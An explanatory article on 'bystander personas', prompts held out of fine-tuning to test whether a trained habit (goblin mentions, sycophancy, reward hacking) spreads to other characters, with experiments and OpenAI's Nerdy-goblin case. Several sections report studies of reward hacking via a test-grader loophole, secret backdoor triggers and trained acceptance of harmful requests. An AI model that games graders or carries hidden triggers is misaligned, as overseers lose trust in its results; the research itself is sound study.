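# Bystander personas: held-out controls in studies that fine-tune a language model on one persona

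## What is a bystander persona, and what is it a control for?

A bystander persona is a character that a language model can play but that researchers leave out of a round of training. They use it to check whether a behaviour the model learned while playing another character also appears in this one.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mention goblins. They took everyday questions from a public training set, had a model work a goblin into each answer, and discarded the answers that lacked one. The answer to a question about the time in Perth, for example, included ancient goblin wisdom about clocks and the sun. They then trained a model on these questions and answers, with the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" before every example. After training, they asked the model new questions and varied the opening sentence to describe a counselor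 who gives compassionate guidance, a merchant who connects buyers and sellers, or a journalist who uncovers the truth. None of these characters had appeared in the goblin training. If the model also mentions goblins as a counselor, the behaviour has spread beyond the role in which the model learned it.

In this design, mentioning goblins is the target behaviour and the helpful assistant is the trained persona. The counselor, merchant and journalist are the bystanders.

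"Bystander persona" is not an established term. Zhao and colleagues refer to "off-prefix" evaluations, "other" prompts and "unseen contexts", where a prefix is any text before the user's question. These terms also cover prompts that are not personas. For example, the test prompts for the goblin model include a string of random characters and an order not to talk about goblins unless they are clearly relevant to the question.

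### Personas, prompts and fine-tuning

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. A persona is the character the model then speaks as.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how training enables one model to speak as many characters. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next words of books, news articles and forum threads, and to do this well it has to represent the people in them. For example, to sensibly continue a story in which David's former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he is also seeking, the model has to represent what David wants. Developers then adjust the model on dialogues, a phase called post-training, which refines one of these many characters, the helpful Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but a bystander test requires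 only that the same model answer differently under different prompts.

The default persona is the assistant character a model adopts when it has no system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared it with 275 other roles, from consultants to ghosts. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model then judged how fully each answer was in character. Some answers only partly fit the role, so prompting a model to play a role does not guarantee that it will. For example, a model told to be a lawyer might offer legal help while still calling itself a language model.

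Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller task. In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies example answers and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more probable. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing power this takes by freezing the original weights and training only some small added matrices that act as a correction to them. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each pairing of a behaviour with a training prompt, so the goblin-trained assistant and the goblin-trained counselor are two different models.

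Reinforcement learning uses no example answers. The model writes its own, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Bystander tests also work with this kind of training. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for solving coding problems under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, then tested it under prompts that were not used in the reinforcement learning.

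None of these methods gives a persona its own compartment. Every character that a model plays runs on the same weights, and a change made for one can reach the others. The training objective does nothing to prevent this. For the goblin experiment, supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of

−log *f*(*y* | *s*, *x*)

where *x* is a question, *y* the goblin answer to it, *s* the system prompt, and *f* the probability that the model gives to *y*. In every example *s* is the same sentence, "You are a helpful assistant". There is no term for the counselor. A model that mentions goblins always and a model that mentions them only after that one sentence can reach equally low values. The training examples fit both rules, and only a test under some other prompt can separate them.

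### Reading a training–evaluation grid

Researchers lay out such tests as a grid, with a row for each trained persona and a column for each test persona. Each cell holds the share of answers that show the target behaviour. The numbers below are invented.

| Goblin training under | Tested as assistant | Tested as counselor | Tested as merchant | Tested as journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no persona (untrained) | 1% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
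| helpful assistant | 60% | 44% | 52% | 48% |
| counselor | 7% | 64% | 6% | 2% |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

The top row shows the baseline rates, which are the rates for the model before any goblin training. A baseline rate can be above zero. The merchant's is 5%, perhaps because merchants in fantasy stories trade with goblins.

In the row for the helpful assistant, 60% is the matched rate, which is the rate when the trained persona is tested as itself. The training worked, though not in every answer. The other cells in that row are bystander rates. The counselor rose from 0% to 44% and the journalist from 1% to 48%. The merchant has the highest rate of the three, 52%, but it started at 5%, so it rose 47 points.

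In the bottom row, the counselor is the trained persona, with a matched rate of 64%, and the helpful assistant is a bystander. The assistant's rate is 7%, against a baseline of 1%, but how much that 6-point difference means depends on how many questions were asked. The merchant's and journalist's rates each changed by one point. The goblin habit spread to the other personas when the assistant was trained on it, but mostly didn't when the counselor was. Narrowness, the matched rate minus the average bystander rate, is 12 points for the assistant and 59 for the counselor.

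Real grids show a similar contrast. Zhao and colleagues built theirs from 120 fine-tuned models and found that the spread varied widely with the training prompt. In the experiment described at the start, which used a small model called Qwen3-4B, the matched rate was 56.0% and the average under all the other prompts was 39.4%. Someone who tested only the helpful assistant would have seen the 56.0% but not that most of the effect also appeared under the other prompts.

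Researchers use a bystander persona to test whether training one persona caused another to behave differently. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, but a researcher can come close to this with a language model, because a copy of the weights from before training still exists. The researcher can give both versions the same persona prompt, such as one for a merchant, and ask them the same questions. The difference between the two versions' rates of the measured behavior estimates the effect of the training on the merchant.

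It is the effect of the whole training, however. The new model has seen goblins, and it has also been through a round of fine-tuning, which may shift a model's behaviour whatever the examples contain. A further comparison helps here, and *Story Imprinting* (2026) has a good instance of it. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In some of the stories the helper, once insulted, turns to subtly harmful advice. When simulated users were rude to it, the original model gave harmful advice in 0.3% of conversations. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9%, and a model whose 6,000 stories included just 100 of the harmful kind did so in 16%. Fine-tuning as such therefore explains less than a point of the rise, and the content of those 100 stories explains nearly all the rest. (The assistant was not a strict bystander in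 this experiment, since in every training example it was the assistant that wrote out the story.)

The choice of behaviour matters for the same reason. Almost any fine-tuning can change how flattering or brief a model is, but it is much less likely to make the model talk about goblins by accident. *Story Imprinting* also uses unusual behaviours in other experiments, where helpful characters start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. If the assistant later talks about bees, one can tell that it learned this from the helpful characters.

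### Negative controls and edited facts

Epidemiologists have long used comparisons that should show no effect. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) describes them as a tool for detecting confounding in observational studies, where a hidden factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Suppose that elderly people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter. The vaccine may be the reason, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. To check, the researcher looks at an outcome that the vaccine cannot influence, such as broken bones. If the vaccinated people also break fewer bones, the two groups differed from the start, so the difference in deaths may not be due to the vaccine either.

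A negative control is useful only if the exposure has no causal effect on it and the hidden factors that could bias the main comparison also affect it. The guidance paper *Negative controls and how to use them* builds both conditions into its procedure. Economists and political scientists use a similar test, called a placebo test. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* cites a definition of a placebo test as a check for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold.

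A bystander persona resembles a negative control outcome in that the researcher intervenes on the assistant and measures the merchant with the same questions and scoring. But a negative control outcome must be one that the intervention is already known not to affect. An epidemiologist knows in advance that a flu vaccine does not strengthen bones, so fewer broken bones among vaccinated people would count against the study. Nobody knows in advance that goblin training leaves the merchant unchanged, and there is good reason to suspect that it won't, since the two personas share their weights. If the merchant starts mentioning goblins, that may be the effect the study set out to find.

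A bystander can work as a control in something like the old sense when developers want to tie a behaviour to one context. For example, they may lock a capability behind a password, or plant a secret trigger so that they can later recognise their own model. The claim is then that the behaviour appears only in that context, and a change in the bystander refutes it. When the question is instead how far a behaviour spreads, the bystander's rate is an outcome, and the control is the same bystander's baseline.

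Machine learning has a closer precedent in fact editing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered the weights of GPT-2 XL so that it would place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. A good edit had to hold across rewordings of the prompt (generalisation) and leave the model's descriptions of similar people unchanged (specificity). The similar person they used for Curie was Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom GPT-2 XL described as an astronomer before the edit. After the Curie edit with two of the older methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. With the method that Meng and colleagues proposed, it still placed him in astronomy. They counted this as a success, although Millikan was no astronomer, because they were testing whether the edit had changed how the model described him.

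Meng and colleagues also found that the result can depend on which untouched facts are tested. An earlier benchmark had checked specificity on unrelated facts picked from a very large pool. Every editing method scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the unedited model, so all of them looked harmless. The researchers then built a dataset called CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects for which the original fact is also true. The unedited model preferred the correct answer on 78.1% of these neighbours. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact, the figure was 40.4%. The unrelated facts were too distant from the edit to reveal this damage. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later used CounterFact's rephrased and neighbouring prompts on a language model with a different architecture.

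Bystander personas are controls for a trained character, roughly as Millikan was for Curie. I would not assume the same result, though, since a fact about Curie is a much smaller thing to change than a habit of speech.

### Three meanings of generalisation

In research on personas, "generalisation" can mean that the trained behaviour spreads to other characters, that it spreads to other topics, or that it persists when someone rewords the prompt. Bystanders test only whether it spreads to other characters.

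In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) study how a persona trained on one topic spreads to others. The title could easily mislead a reader who comes to it from the goblin experiment, because they use "persona" to mean a pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They trained five models to give unsafe medical advice and then asked for advice on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and other matters. The more unsafe a model had become on medicine, the more unsafe it was on home repairs, and all five models lay near one line once the rates were on a suitable scale. The results don't show what the same models would do if a prompt told them to be a merchant.

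If a researcher asks the assistant general questions and the merchant questions about trade, a low rate for the merchant may come from the character or from the topic. Zhao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the same held-out questions under every prompt.

A reworded prompt still describes the same persona, so it is not a bystander. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, try to make a model lose a persona, such as a sycophantic one. They distinguish the persona, a pattern in what the model does, from the prompts that bring it out. They build their training data from five wordings of the instruction and test with five new wordings on 50 new questions. If the model is still sycophantic under a new wording, the persona has survived. In the goblin experiment, the equivalent would be to replace "You are a helpful assistant" with "Act as a supportive AI helper". Goblins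 under the new sentence would show that the behaviour does not depend on the exact words, but not whether it had spread to the merchant. A researcher who counted that sentence as a bystander would wrongly report spillover to a separate character.

Li and colleagues hold that unlearning one persona should leave unrelated personas intact. Their benchmark pairs each unwanted persona with a desirable counterpart (the sycophant's is honest and supportive) and measures how well the counterpart survives. But the counterpart is not a bystander, however well it survives, because its answers are part of the data the benchmark supplies for unlearning and so help steer the training.

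It is sometimes hard to tell a reworded persona from a new one. Zhao and colleagues trained one model under "You are a helpful assistant" and counted the empty prompt and "You are a tool-using AI assistant" among the "other" contexts. These prompts are worded differently from the training prompt, but it is doubtful that they define separate characters, and an average that includes them partly measures the trained persona.

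## Have behaviours trained into one persona turned up in others?

Zhao and colleagues chose goblins because ChatGPT had already developed a habit of mentioning them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one ChatGPT personality. The reward led the company's models to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, mostly under that personality but also outside it.

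### The goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and asked for playful language that undercuts pretension. OpenAI also trained its models to play this personality, using a reinforcement learning reward for the Nerdy style that it applied only under the Nerdy prompt. Nerdy is therefore the trained persona, and ChatGPT without that prompt is close to a bystander.

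OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. After the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures are relative, so a rise from four mentions per million answers to eleven would also count as 175%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

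With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more frequent still, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". If both shares describe the same traffic, one can work out how far apart the rates were. Imagine 100,000 responses with 300 goblin mentions between them. The 2,500 Nerdy responses hold about 200 of the mentions, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses hold about 100, or roughly 0.1 per 100. The ratio of the two rates is

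(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so a Nerdy response held, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response. The total of 300 is invented, but the ratio does not depend on it.

Part of that gap may come from the users. People who pick a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy games more often than other users do, so goblins would appear in the answers regardless of the training. An experimenter could control for this by asking the same questions under both prompts, which isn't possible with ordinary traffic.

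OpenAI's audit of the training avoids this problem because it compared answers to the same task. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that did not, and looked at how its reward signals had scored them. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had meant to encourage playfulness and did not know it was also rewarding these words.

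That explains the goblins under the Nerdy prompt. To find out why they also appeared without it, OpenAI tracked how often the words came up during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Of the figures OpenAI published, this is the closest to a bystander test, because it follows both conditions through the same training.

Two rates can rise by the same proportion but by very different absolute amounts. If both rates doubled in the invented traffic example, Nerdy would go from 8 goblin mentions per 100 responses to 16, while the rest of ChatGPT would go from about 0.1 to 0.2. But other responses outnumber Nerdy ones by 39 to 1, so they would still supply a third of the additional goblin mentions.

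OpenAI concluded that the wider habit had spread from the Nerdy training. This is plausible, but the comparison has no control. The Nerdy reward was one of several signals in the training, and another of them may also have favoured creature words. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and see whether the model still came to mention goblins more often outside the Nerdy persona. OpenAI does not mention such a run in its account, and it would presumably be expensive for a model of that size.

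### Reused outputs and new releases

Goblins can also reach other personas through the training data. OpenAI describes a loop that starts when reinforcement learning rewards a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, so the model produces more goblins as training goes on. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model becomes more likely still to mention them. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics of the same family. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

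Reusing one persona's answers to train another is different from spillover through shared weights. If developers fine-tune the ordinary assistant on answers about goblins written under the Nerdy prompt, they are training it on goblins directly, so it is no longer a bystander. Filtering creature words out of the fine-tuning data stops this reuse, but rewarding goblins under Nerdy could still change the weights that every persona shares. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but did not report how much effect each step had.

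GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet its responses mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward, the reused outputs or both may have contributed. But releases can also differ in their data, their training methods and the questions people ask them, and any of these can change how often a rare word appears. Neither this rise nor the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 can therefore show that the Nerdy reward was responsible.

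The later fall in goblin mentions is also hard to interpret. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy, we would expect such a drop even if the model's weights hadn't changed, because users could no longer select the prompt that produced most of them.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5 that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the wording. The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex but does not remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer the original behaviour.

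### The Nerdy sentence in a small model

Zhao and colleagues used the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt as one of their personas and trained the goblin habit with supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. The habit mostly stayed with the persona it was trained on. Narrowness was 61.9 points for the model trained under the Nerdy sentence. For models trained under "You are a helpful assistant", it was 16.6 points in Qwen3-4B and 9.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. In a related set of runs under prompts other than the default, the average matched rate was 63.8% and the average rate elsewhere was 0.4%.

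This result is closer than it looks to OpenAI's finding that Nerdy goblins spread. A rate of 63.8% is about 160 times a rate of 0.4%, so goblins were even more concentrated in these small models than in ChatGPT. And 0.4% could still be a large relative increase if the untrained model almost never mentions goblins. Much of the disagreement comes from how the rates were compared. Zhao and colleagues subtracted one rate from the other and found a narrow behaviour, while OpenAI compared proportional growth and found that the behaviour spread.

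### Reward hacking under prompts that forbid it

One of the more serious habits that can spread is reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. According to Zhao and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that reward hacking learned under one system prompt persisted even under prompts that explicitly prohibited it. Zhao and colleagues then saw the same thing in a small model.

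The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. Each problem ended with a note that a run_tests() function would evaluate the solution. Because of a loophole, the grader also accepted a run_tests() function written by the model if it ran without an error, so the model could get the same reward as for a correct solution by writing a test that checked nothing. The system prompt described an expert Python programmer throughout training. They then gave the model held-out problems under four prompts and counted the answers that combined a wrong solution with a model-written test that passed.

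| System prompt in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Python programmer (trained) | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| No system prompt | 0.0% | 41.8% |
| Helpful assistant | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| Solve problems normally, do not reward hack | 0.0% | 53.6% |

*Reward hacking rates from Zhao and colleagues, with standard deviations of 6 to 9 points after training.*

The average over the three prompts not used in training is 50.0%, slightly above the matched rate. The model cheated as often when told not to as it did under the prompt it was trained with. The training also produced some of the improvement the researchers wanted, and this spread too. Accuracy under the helpful assistant prompt rose from 37.3% to 43.3%, although the runs varied by about five points.

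The experiment is weaker evidence about personas than the table might suggest. Every problem mentioned run_tests(), whatever the system prompt was, so a model could have learned to define that function whenever a question names it, regardless of the system prompt. The test prompts also differ mainly in their instructions, and none describes a character as distinct as a merchant or a ghost.

In another experiment by the same group, instructions limited the spread of the trained behaviour more but did not prevent it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. When a system prompt described the model as a "harmless assistant" that must refuse such requests, the rate rose from 0% before training to 26.2% after it. Under a prompt describing a malicious AI, it rose from 76.1% to 100%. The training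 therefore raised the rate by a similar amount for both characters, 26.2 points for the harmless one and 23.9 for the malicious one.

### Asking for the behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, researchers try to contain a bad behaviour by using a training prompt that openly asks for it or permits it. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the prompt and behave well once the prompt is gone.

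*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports success in keeping a trained behaviour from carrying over. Its models had to write an arithmetic expression that a test file would check, and they could cheat by tampering with the check. During training, the prompt included an instruction that pointed to this loophole, and two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, came to exploit it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the cheating almost disappeared.

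The same technique worked poorly for Zhao and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B on the LeetCode problems under a prompt that explained the loophole and promised full marks for exploiting it. The model still cheated when that prompt was absent, in 23.3% of answers with no system prompt, 45.1% when prompted as a helpful assistant and 39.1% when told not to cheat. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17.4 points.

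It isn't clear why the two experiments disagree. The reminder of run_tests() in every LeetCode problem may have been enough to trigger the trick even after the prompt changed, or the models in *Countdown-Code* may have been mostly following an instruction. A model that cheats only when told how to may have learned very little from the training that could carry over to other personas. Testing this second explanation would require the untrained models' cheating rate with the same instruction.

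### Secret triggers

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a strange enough prompt would confine a behaviour to conversations containing that prompt. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model should show only when a secret trigger is present. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same trigger as the system prompt. They trained separate models for four triggers, one of which was a persona, a homunculus born from alchemy.

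For the test, the researchers asked general questions, unrelated to finance, under the trigger and under five other prompts: the default, a generic assistant and three personas. They measured how often the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what developers intend.

| Trigger in the training | Misaligned with the trigger | Misaligned under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
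| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| A homunculus | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |

*Results of ordinary fine-tuning, from Zhao and colleagues.*

None of the triggers confined the misalignment well. With the session number, the model was nearly as misaligned without the trigger as with it. The homunculus contained the behaviour best, but more than a quarter of the answers under other prompts were still misaligned. The comparison does not include a baseline rate for the original model. That rate was probably low, because models trained with the safeguard described below had rates of only 2.1% to 4.6% under the other prompts.

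As in the goblin experiment, the reason is probably that the prompt never varied, so the training data contained no information about how to behave without it.

### Examples of when not to do it

Developers can supply the missing information by adding contrasting examples of the model behaving normally in another context. Zhao and colleagues did this for the helpful assistant that talks about goblins. Before the training, they had the original model answer questions with no system prompt, then mixed these ordinary answers into the goblin data. A model that mentions goblins in every answer now does badly on part of its training data.

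With the ordinary answers included, the average goblin rate under the other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0% in Qwen3-4B, while the matched rate rose slightly, from 56.0% to 62.7%. For reward hacking taught by example, the rate under the other prompts fell from 69.5% to 9.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, that rate fell from 87.1% to 25.0%.

The ordinary answers all came from the default persona, so it is no longer a bystander. The counselor, the merchant and the journalist are still bystanders, and they benefited too. The average fell by 35 points, and the default persona alone could have lowered it by only about six, even by going from 100% to zero, because the average covers at least 17 prompts.

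Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that compares probabilities directly instead of using sampled answers. They added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = goblin loss + average over *x* of *D*( *f*₀(· | *s*₀, *x*) ‖ *f*(· | *s*₀, *x*) )

Here *f*₀ is the model before training, *f* the model in training, *s*₀ the default prompt and *x* a question. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The penalty grows as the default persona's answers move away from those it gave before training. The penalty had nearly the same effect as the ordinary answers, with a goblin rate of 4.5% under other prompts. It is also the safeguard that reduced the backdoored models' misalignment without the trigger to between 2.1% and 4.6%, while they stayed about as misaligned as before when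 the trigger was present.

With reinforcement learning, a similar penalty prevented the behaviour instead of confining it to the programmer prompt used in training. Reward hacking on the LeetCode problems fell to zero under the three other prompts, but it also fell to 0.2% under the programmer prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. If the penalty discourages the exploit early on, the model rarely tries it and never learns that it earns reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples supply the behaviour, so the model learns it anyway.

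Training data can also include contrasts from the start. In the *Story Imprinting* experiment with 100 stories of insulted helpers, the model gave harmful advice to 16% of rude users and to no polite ones. The other 5,900 stories showed helpers giving good advice to polite people, and each harmful story opened with both characters being polite and the helper still being useful. From these examples, the model learned to give harmful advice only when the user was rude.

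In the same paper, the researchers also trained a model on stories in which helpful characters had a habit involving bees and dismissive characters had one involving crows. After this training, the ordinary assistant mostly picked up the bee habit. When a system prompt made the model unhelpful and dismissive, it showed the crow habit more often. The model had not been trained under that system prompt, so a habit learned from story characters had reached a persona created only for the test.

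A lack of contrasting examples may also help explain why ChatGPT's goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI's training included answers outside that personality, but the company's account doesn't suggest that any reward penalised goblins in them. Without such a reward, those answers would not have taught the model to mention goblins only to Nerdy users. Reusing the model's outputs in training would have encouraged the spread by adding examples of goblins in ordinary answers.

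But contrasting examples in the training data cannot explain every difference between these cases. When Zhao and colleagues trained the helpful assistant on goblin data, the habit spread to 39.4% of answers elsewhere. When they used the same kind of data with a different prompt, and still no contrasting examples, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the trained persona and 0.4% elsewhere. The amount of spread also depends on the behaviour. In the matching runs for reward hacking, the rate was 78.0% under the trained persona and 27.0% elsewhere. For sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, the rates were 67.1% and 46.1%, though an untrained model may already confirm some wrong answers.

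## What determines which other personas are affected?

Zhao and colleagues trained different personas on the same goblin answers, but the habit spread widely from the helpful assistant and hardly at all from some other characters. Their explanation, the Persona Hierarchy Model, is that the default persona influences a language model's answers under every prompt, including prompts that describe someone else, so a change to the default persona affects all the others.

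### A default persona beneath the others

On this account, a prompt describing a merchant adds a local persona, a character specific to that prompt, without switching the default persona off. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mostly brings out the default persona, so fine-tuning under it changes something the merchant, the counselor and the journalist share. Fine-tuning under the merchant prompt can instead change a part only the merchant uses, in which case the goblins appear only in the merchant's responses.

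Zhao and colleagues motivate the idea with their experiment on harmful requests, in which the default persona's habits partly persisted under prompts that opposed them.

The same pattern could arise without a hierarchy of personas if system prompts were simply weak instructions. But the Persona Hierarchy Model also predicts, more specifically, that a behaviour should spread more widely the closer its trained persona is to the default.

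### Measuring persona distance

To test the prediction, Zhao and colleagues used the model's activations to measure how close two personas are. Activations are the values that each layer computes as the model processes text. At every token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a long list of these values, which can be treated as a vector.

The researchers placed a system prompt before each of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They recorded the vector at the last token of the input, where the model is about to begin its answer, and averaged it over all the passages:

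μ(*s*) = (1/*N*) Σ *h*(*s*, *x*ᵢ)

Here *s* is the system prompt, *xᵢ* a passage, *N* the number of passages and *h* the vector at one layer. Every prompt gets the same passages, so a difference between two averages comes from the prompts.

The persona distance between *s* and the default prompt *s*₀ is then

*d*(*s*, *s*₀) = average over layers of [1 − cos( μ(*s*), μ(*s*₀) )]

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so their distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Real personas can be even closer. The opening sentence of ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt, which Zhao and colleagues call the Playful Mentor, lay 0.0221 from the default, an angle of about 12 degrees.

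The average covers only a band of middle layers, 11 to 19 of the 36 in Qwen3-4B and 6 to 14 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Early layers mostly encode the wording of the prompt, and late ones increasingly specialise in predicting the next token. The researchers checked this choice on Qwen3-4B models that they had trained to reward hack, by replacing the activations with those of the original model, one layer at a time. Replacing early or late layers' activations left the reward hacking intact. In one of the models, replacing those at layer 16 reduced it from 72% to 46%.

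This method gives a vector for any prompt, even a string of random letters that describes no persona. Two prompts' vectors may therefore be far apart because the prompts differ in length or style, so the term "persona distance" is partly an interpretation.

### Distance and spread in 120 models

Zhao and colleagues measured each prompt's distance from the default before fine-tuning, then compared that distance with how narrow the learned behaviour was after training under that prompt. They used 15 training prompts, four behaviours and two models, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. The characters included an angel, a cyborg, a secretary and an amnesiac who wakes each day with no memory of the past.

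The four behaviours were goblin mentions, sycophancy, reward hacking and concise reasoning. The researchers taught concise reasoning with short, correct solutions to maths problems. Length has no rate, so they measured narrowness for this behaviour as the percentage by which answers were shorter under the trained prompt than under the others. For example, a model that used 200 tokens under the trained prompt and 250 under the others had a narrowness of 20%.

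Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower behaviours. The researchers calculated the correlation separately for each behaviour and averaged the four results.

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.47 |

*Correlation between a training prompt's distance from the default and narrowness, from Zhao and colleagues.*

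The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. Both equal 1 for a perfect positive relationship. Randomly shuffling the data produced Pearson correlations as strong as the observed ones less than once in 10,000 tries.

The paper's abstract states the relationship backwards. It describes the 0.72 as a positive correlation between narrowness and "similarity" to the default persona, but the calculation in the body uses distance from the default. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that behaviours spread least from personas that resemble the default, which is the opposite of what the researchers found.

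The size of these correlations also calls for caution. The Spearman values are lower than the Pearson values, which can happen when a few extreme prompts raise the Pearson value. The prompts include the random characters and plain instructions such as "Keep your reasoning short and concise". If these lie far from the default, they may strengthen the correlation without providing much evidence about characters. The 120 models are also not fully independent, because the same prompts recur across the behaviours, so one unusual prompt can affect several correlations.

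Zhao and colleagues say that distance can be used to rank training prompts by how narrow the result will be, but that it is not a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread. They do not claim that the relationship is linear for every behaviour. If the merchant is further from the default than the counselor, a habit of mentioning goblins will probably spread less when it is trained into the merchant. But the distances cannot be used to predict whether the journalist will then mention goblins in 2% of answers or in 30%.

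### Moving a persona towards the default

A correlation doesn't show whether the distance itself matters or only accompanies something else that does, so Zhao and colleagues changed the distance. They collected the default persona's responses to 8,000 web texts and trained the model to give the same responses under the Playful Mentor prompt. This training contained none of the target behaviours. They then taught the model goblins, sycophancy or reward hacking under the Playful Mentor prompt, as before.

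For comparison, the study also aligned the Playful Mentor with three other characters, and one run aligned two unrelated characters with each other. One of those two was the Echo, a consciousness left over from extinct societies.

| Alignment before the behaviour training | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
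| Playful Mentor with the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful Mentor with the amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful Mentor with the angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful Mentor with the competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo with the amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

*Narrowness in percentage points after training under the Playful Mentor prompt, and that prompt's distance from the default after alignment, from Zhao and colleagues.*

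Aligning the Playful Mentor with the default reduced the narrowness of reward hacking from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the model cheated about as often under the other prompts as under the trained one. Alignment with the default lowered narrowness in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour tested. For reward hacking under the competitor prompt, narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

Similarity between prompts would explain a spread from the Playful Mentor to the default without a hierarchy, but not the spread to other personas. Two prompts that produce the same answers are nearly the same prompt to the model, so a habit learned under one appears under the other. But narrowness uses the average over all the other prompts, including the merchant and the angel, which had not been aligned with anything. For reward hacking, this average reached the matched rate.

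In the control run, aligning the Echo with the amnesiac barely changed the Playful Mentor's distance from the default, but sycophancy narrowness still fell by 9 points and reward-hacking narrowness rose by 7.5. Any extra training can apparently change these numbers, so the smaller differences between the amnesiac, the angel and the competitor are hard to interpret. The falls of about 20 points after alignment with the default are harder to explain this way.

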